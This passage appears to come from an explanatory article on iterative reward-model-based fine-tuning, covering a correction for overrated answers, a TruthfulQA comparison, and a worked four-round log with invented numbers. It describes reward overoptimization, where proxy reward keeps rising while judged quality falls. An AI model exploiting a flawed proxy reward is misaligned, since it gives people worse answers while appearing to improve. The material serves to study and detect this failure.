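where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. If the answer was overrated, its score falls, and if it was underrated, its score rises. The change in score after retraining can therefore help identify overrated answers, even when nobody knows $U$. The proposed method adds a multiple of this estimated correction to the score before choosing the best answer.

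They tested this on a procedure close to RAFT. For each of 500 prompts, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight answers and learned from the selected one. The reward model then trained on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. A separate language model judged the resulting policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Correction added to the score | Wins against standard selection | Losses | Ties |
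|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the simulated annotator's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Estimated from changes in the reward model | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The larger advantage came from information that a real developer wouldn't have. The researchers used the simulated annotator's preferences for all eight candidates to calculate that correction, while standard selection used only the reward model. The practical version had a much smaller lead, and that result comes from a single training run.

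The simulated annotator also preferred text with high probability under a small Llama model, but that probability is a weak proxy for truthfulness. The comparison left out the starting policy, so it doesn't show whether standard selection made the model worse.

Retraining took place in every one of these runs, so they don't show that retraining is worse than keeping the old reward model. They do suggest that a developer shouldn't count on the full gain in Gao's formula. The simulation favours keeping all old comparisons and using a reward model with enough capacity. (In the language-model test, the researchers trained only its final layer.)

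A developer who retrains the reward model should also score one batch of answers with both the old and new models. Reading the answers whose scores fell most, after allowing for any overall shift, may show what the old model was overrating. The new model's scores may have a different scale, so the developer should replace the old cutoff with one based on the share of answers it keeps.

### A worked log of four rounds

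A workable rule is to start another round only if the last one produced a clear gain in gold reward. The log below illustrates this rule with **invented numbers**. The proxy reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the starting policy. After each round, people compare the new policy with the starting policy on 400 prompts. Diversity is the distinct-2 value of the answers kept for that round, which come from the previous round's policy. It is 0.26 for an unfiltered batch from the starting policy.

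| Round | Cutoff | Kept share | Mean proxy reward after the round | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 0.7 | 63% | 61% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 21% | 1.2 | 71% | 66% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 21% | 1.6 | 77% | 64% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 34% | 1.9 | 81% | 54% | 0.11 |

The developer should stop after measuring round 3 and keep the policy from round 2. Round 1 brought a clear improvement. Round 2 raised the win rate by another 5 points, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points for a difference between two such samples. A developer applying the rule strictly would stop there and keep round 2. Diversity was stable and the reward model's prediction was still fairly close to the judges' verdict, so continuing to round 3 is defensible, but only as a cautious trial.

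The first warning in round 3 comes before fine-tuning, when the diversity of the kept answers drops from 0.24 to 0.18. The developer should pause there and read the highest-scoring answers. If the developer trains on the kept answers anyway, the proxy reward rises by 0.4 but the actual win rate falls 2 points to 64%. That drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the round helped, and the gap between the predicted and actual win rates has grown from 5 points to 13. Stopping slightly too early near the peak sacrifices little performance, so the developer doesn't need to wait for proof of a decline.

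Continuing to round 4 lowers the actual win rate to 54%, too close to 50% to show that the policy is still better than the one it started from. The round's cutoff is 0.8 above the previous policy's mean, the same distance as in rounds 2 and 3, yet the kept share jumps from 21% to 34%. Many answers now score highly, and they resemble one another. ReST's rule would have allowed all four rounds, because the proxy reward rose every time.

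To continue the run, the developer could collect new comparisons of answers from rounds 2 and 3, add them to the original comparisons and retrain the reward model. Training would then resume from the round 2 policy, with a new cutoff and a fresh batch of answers.
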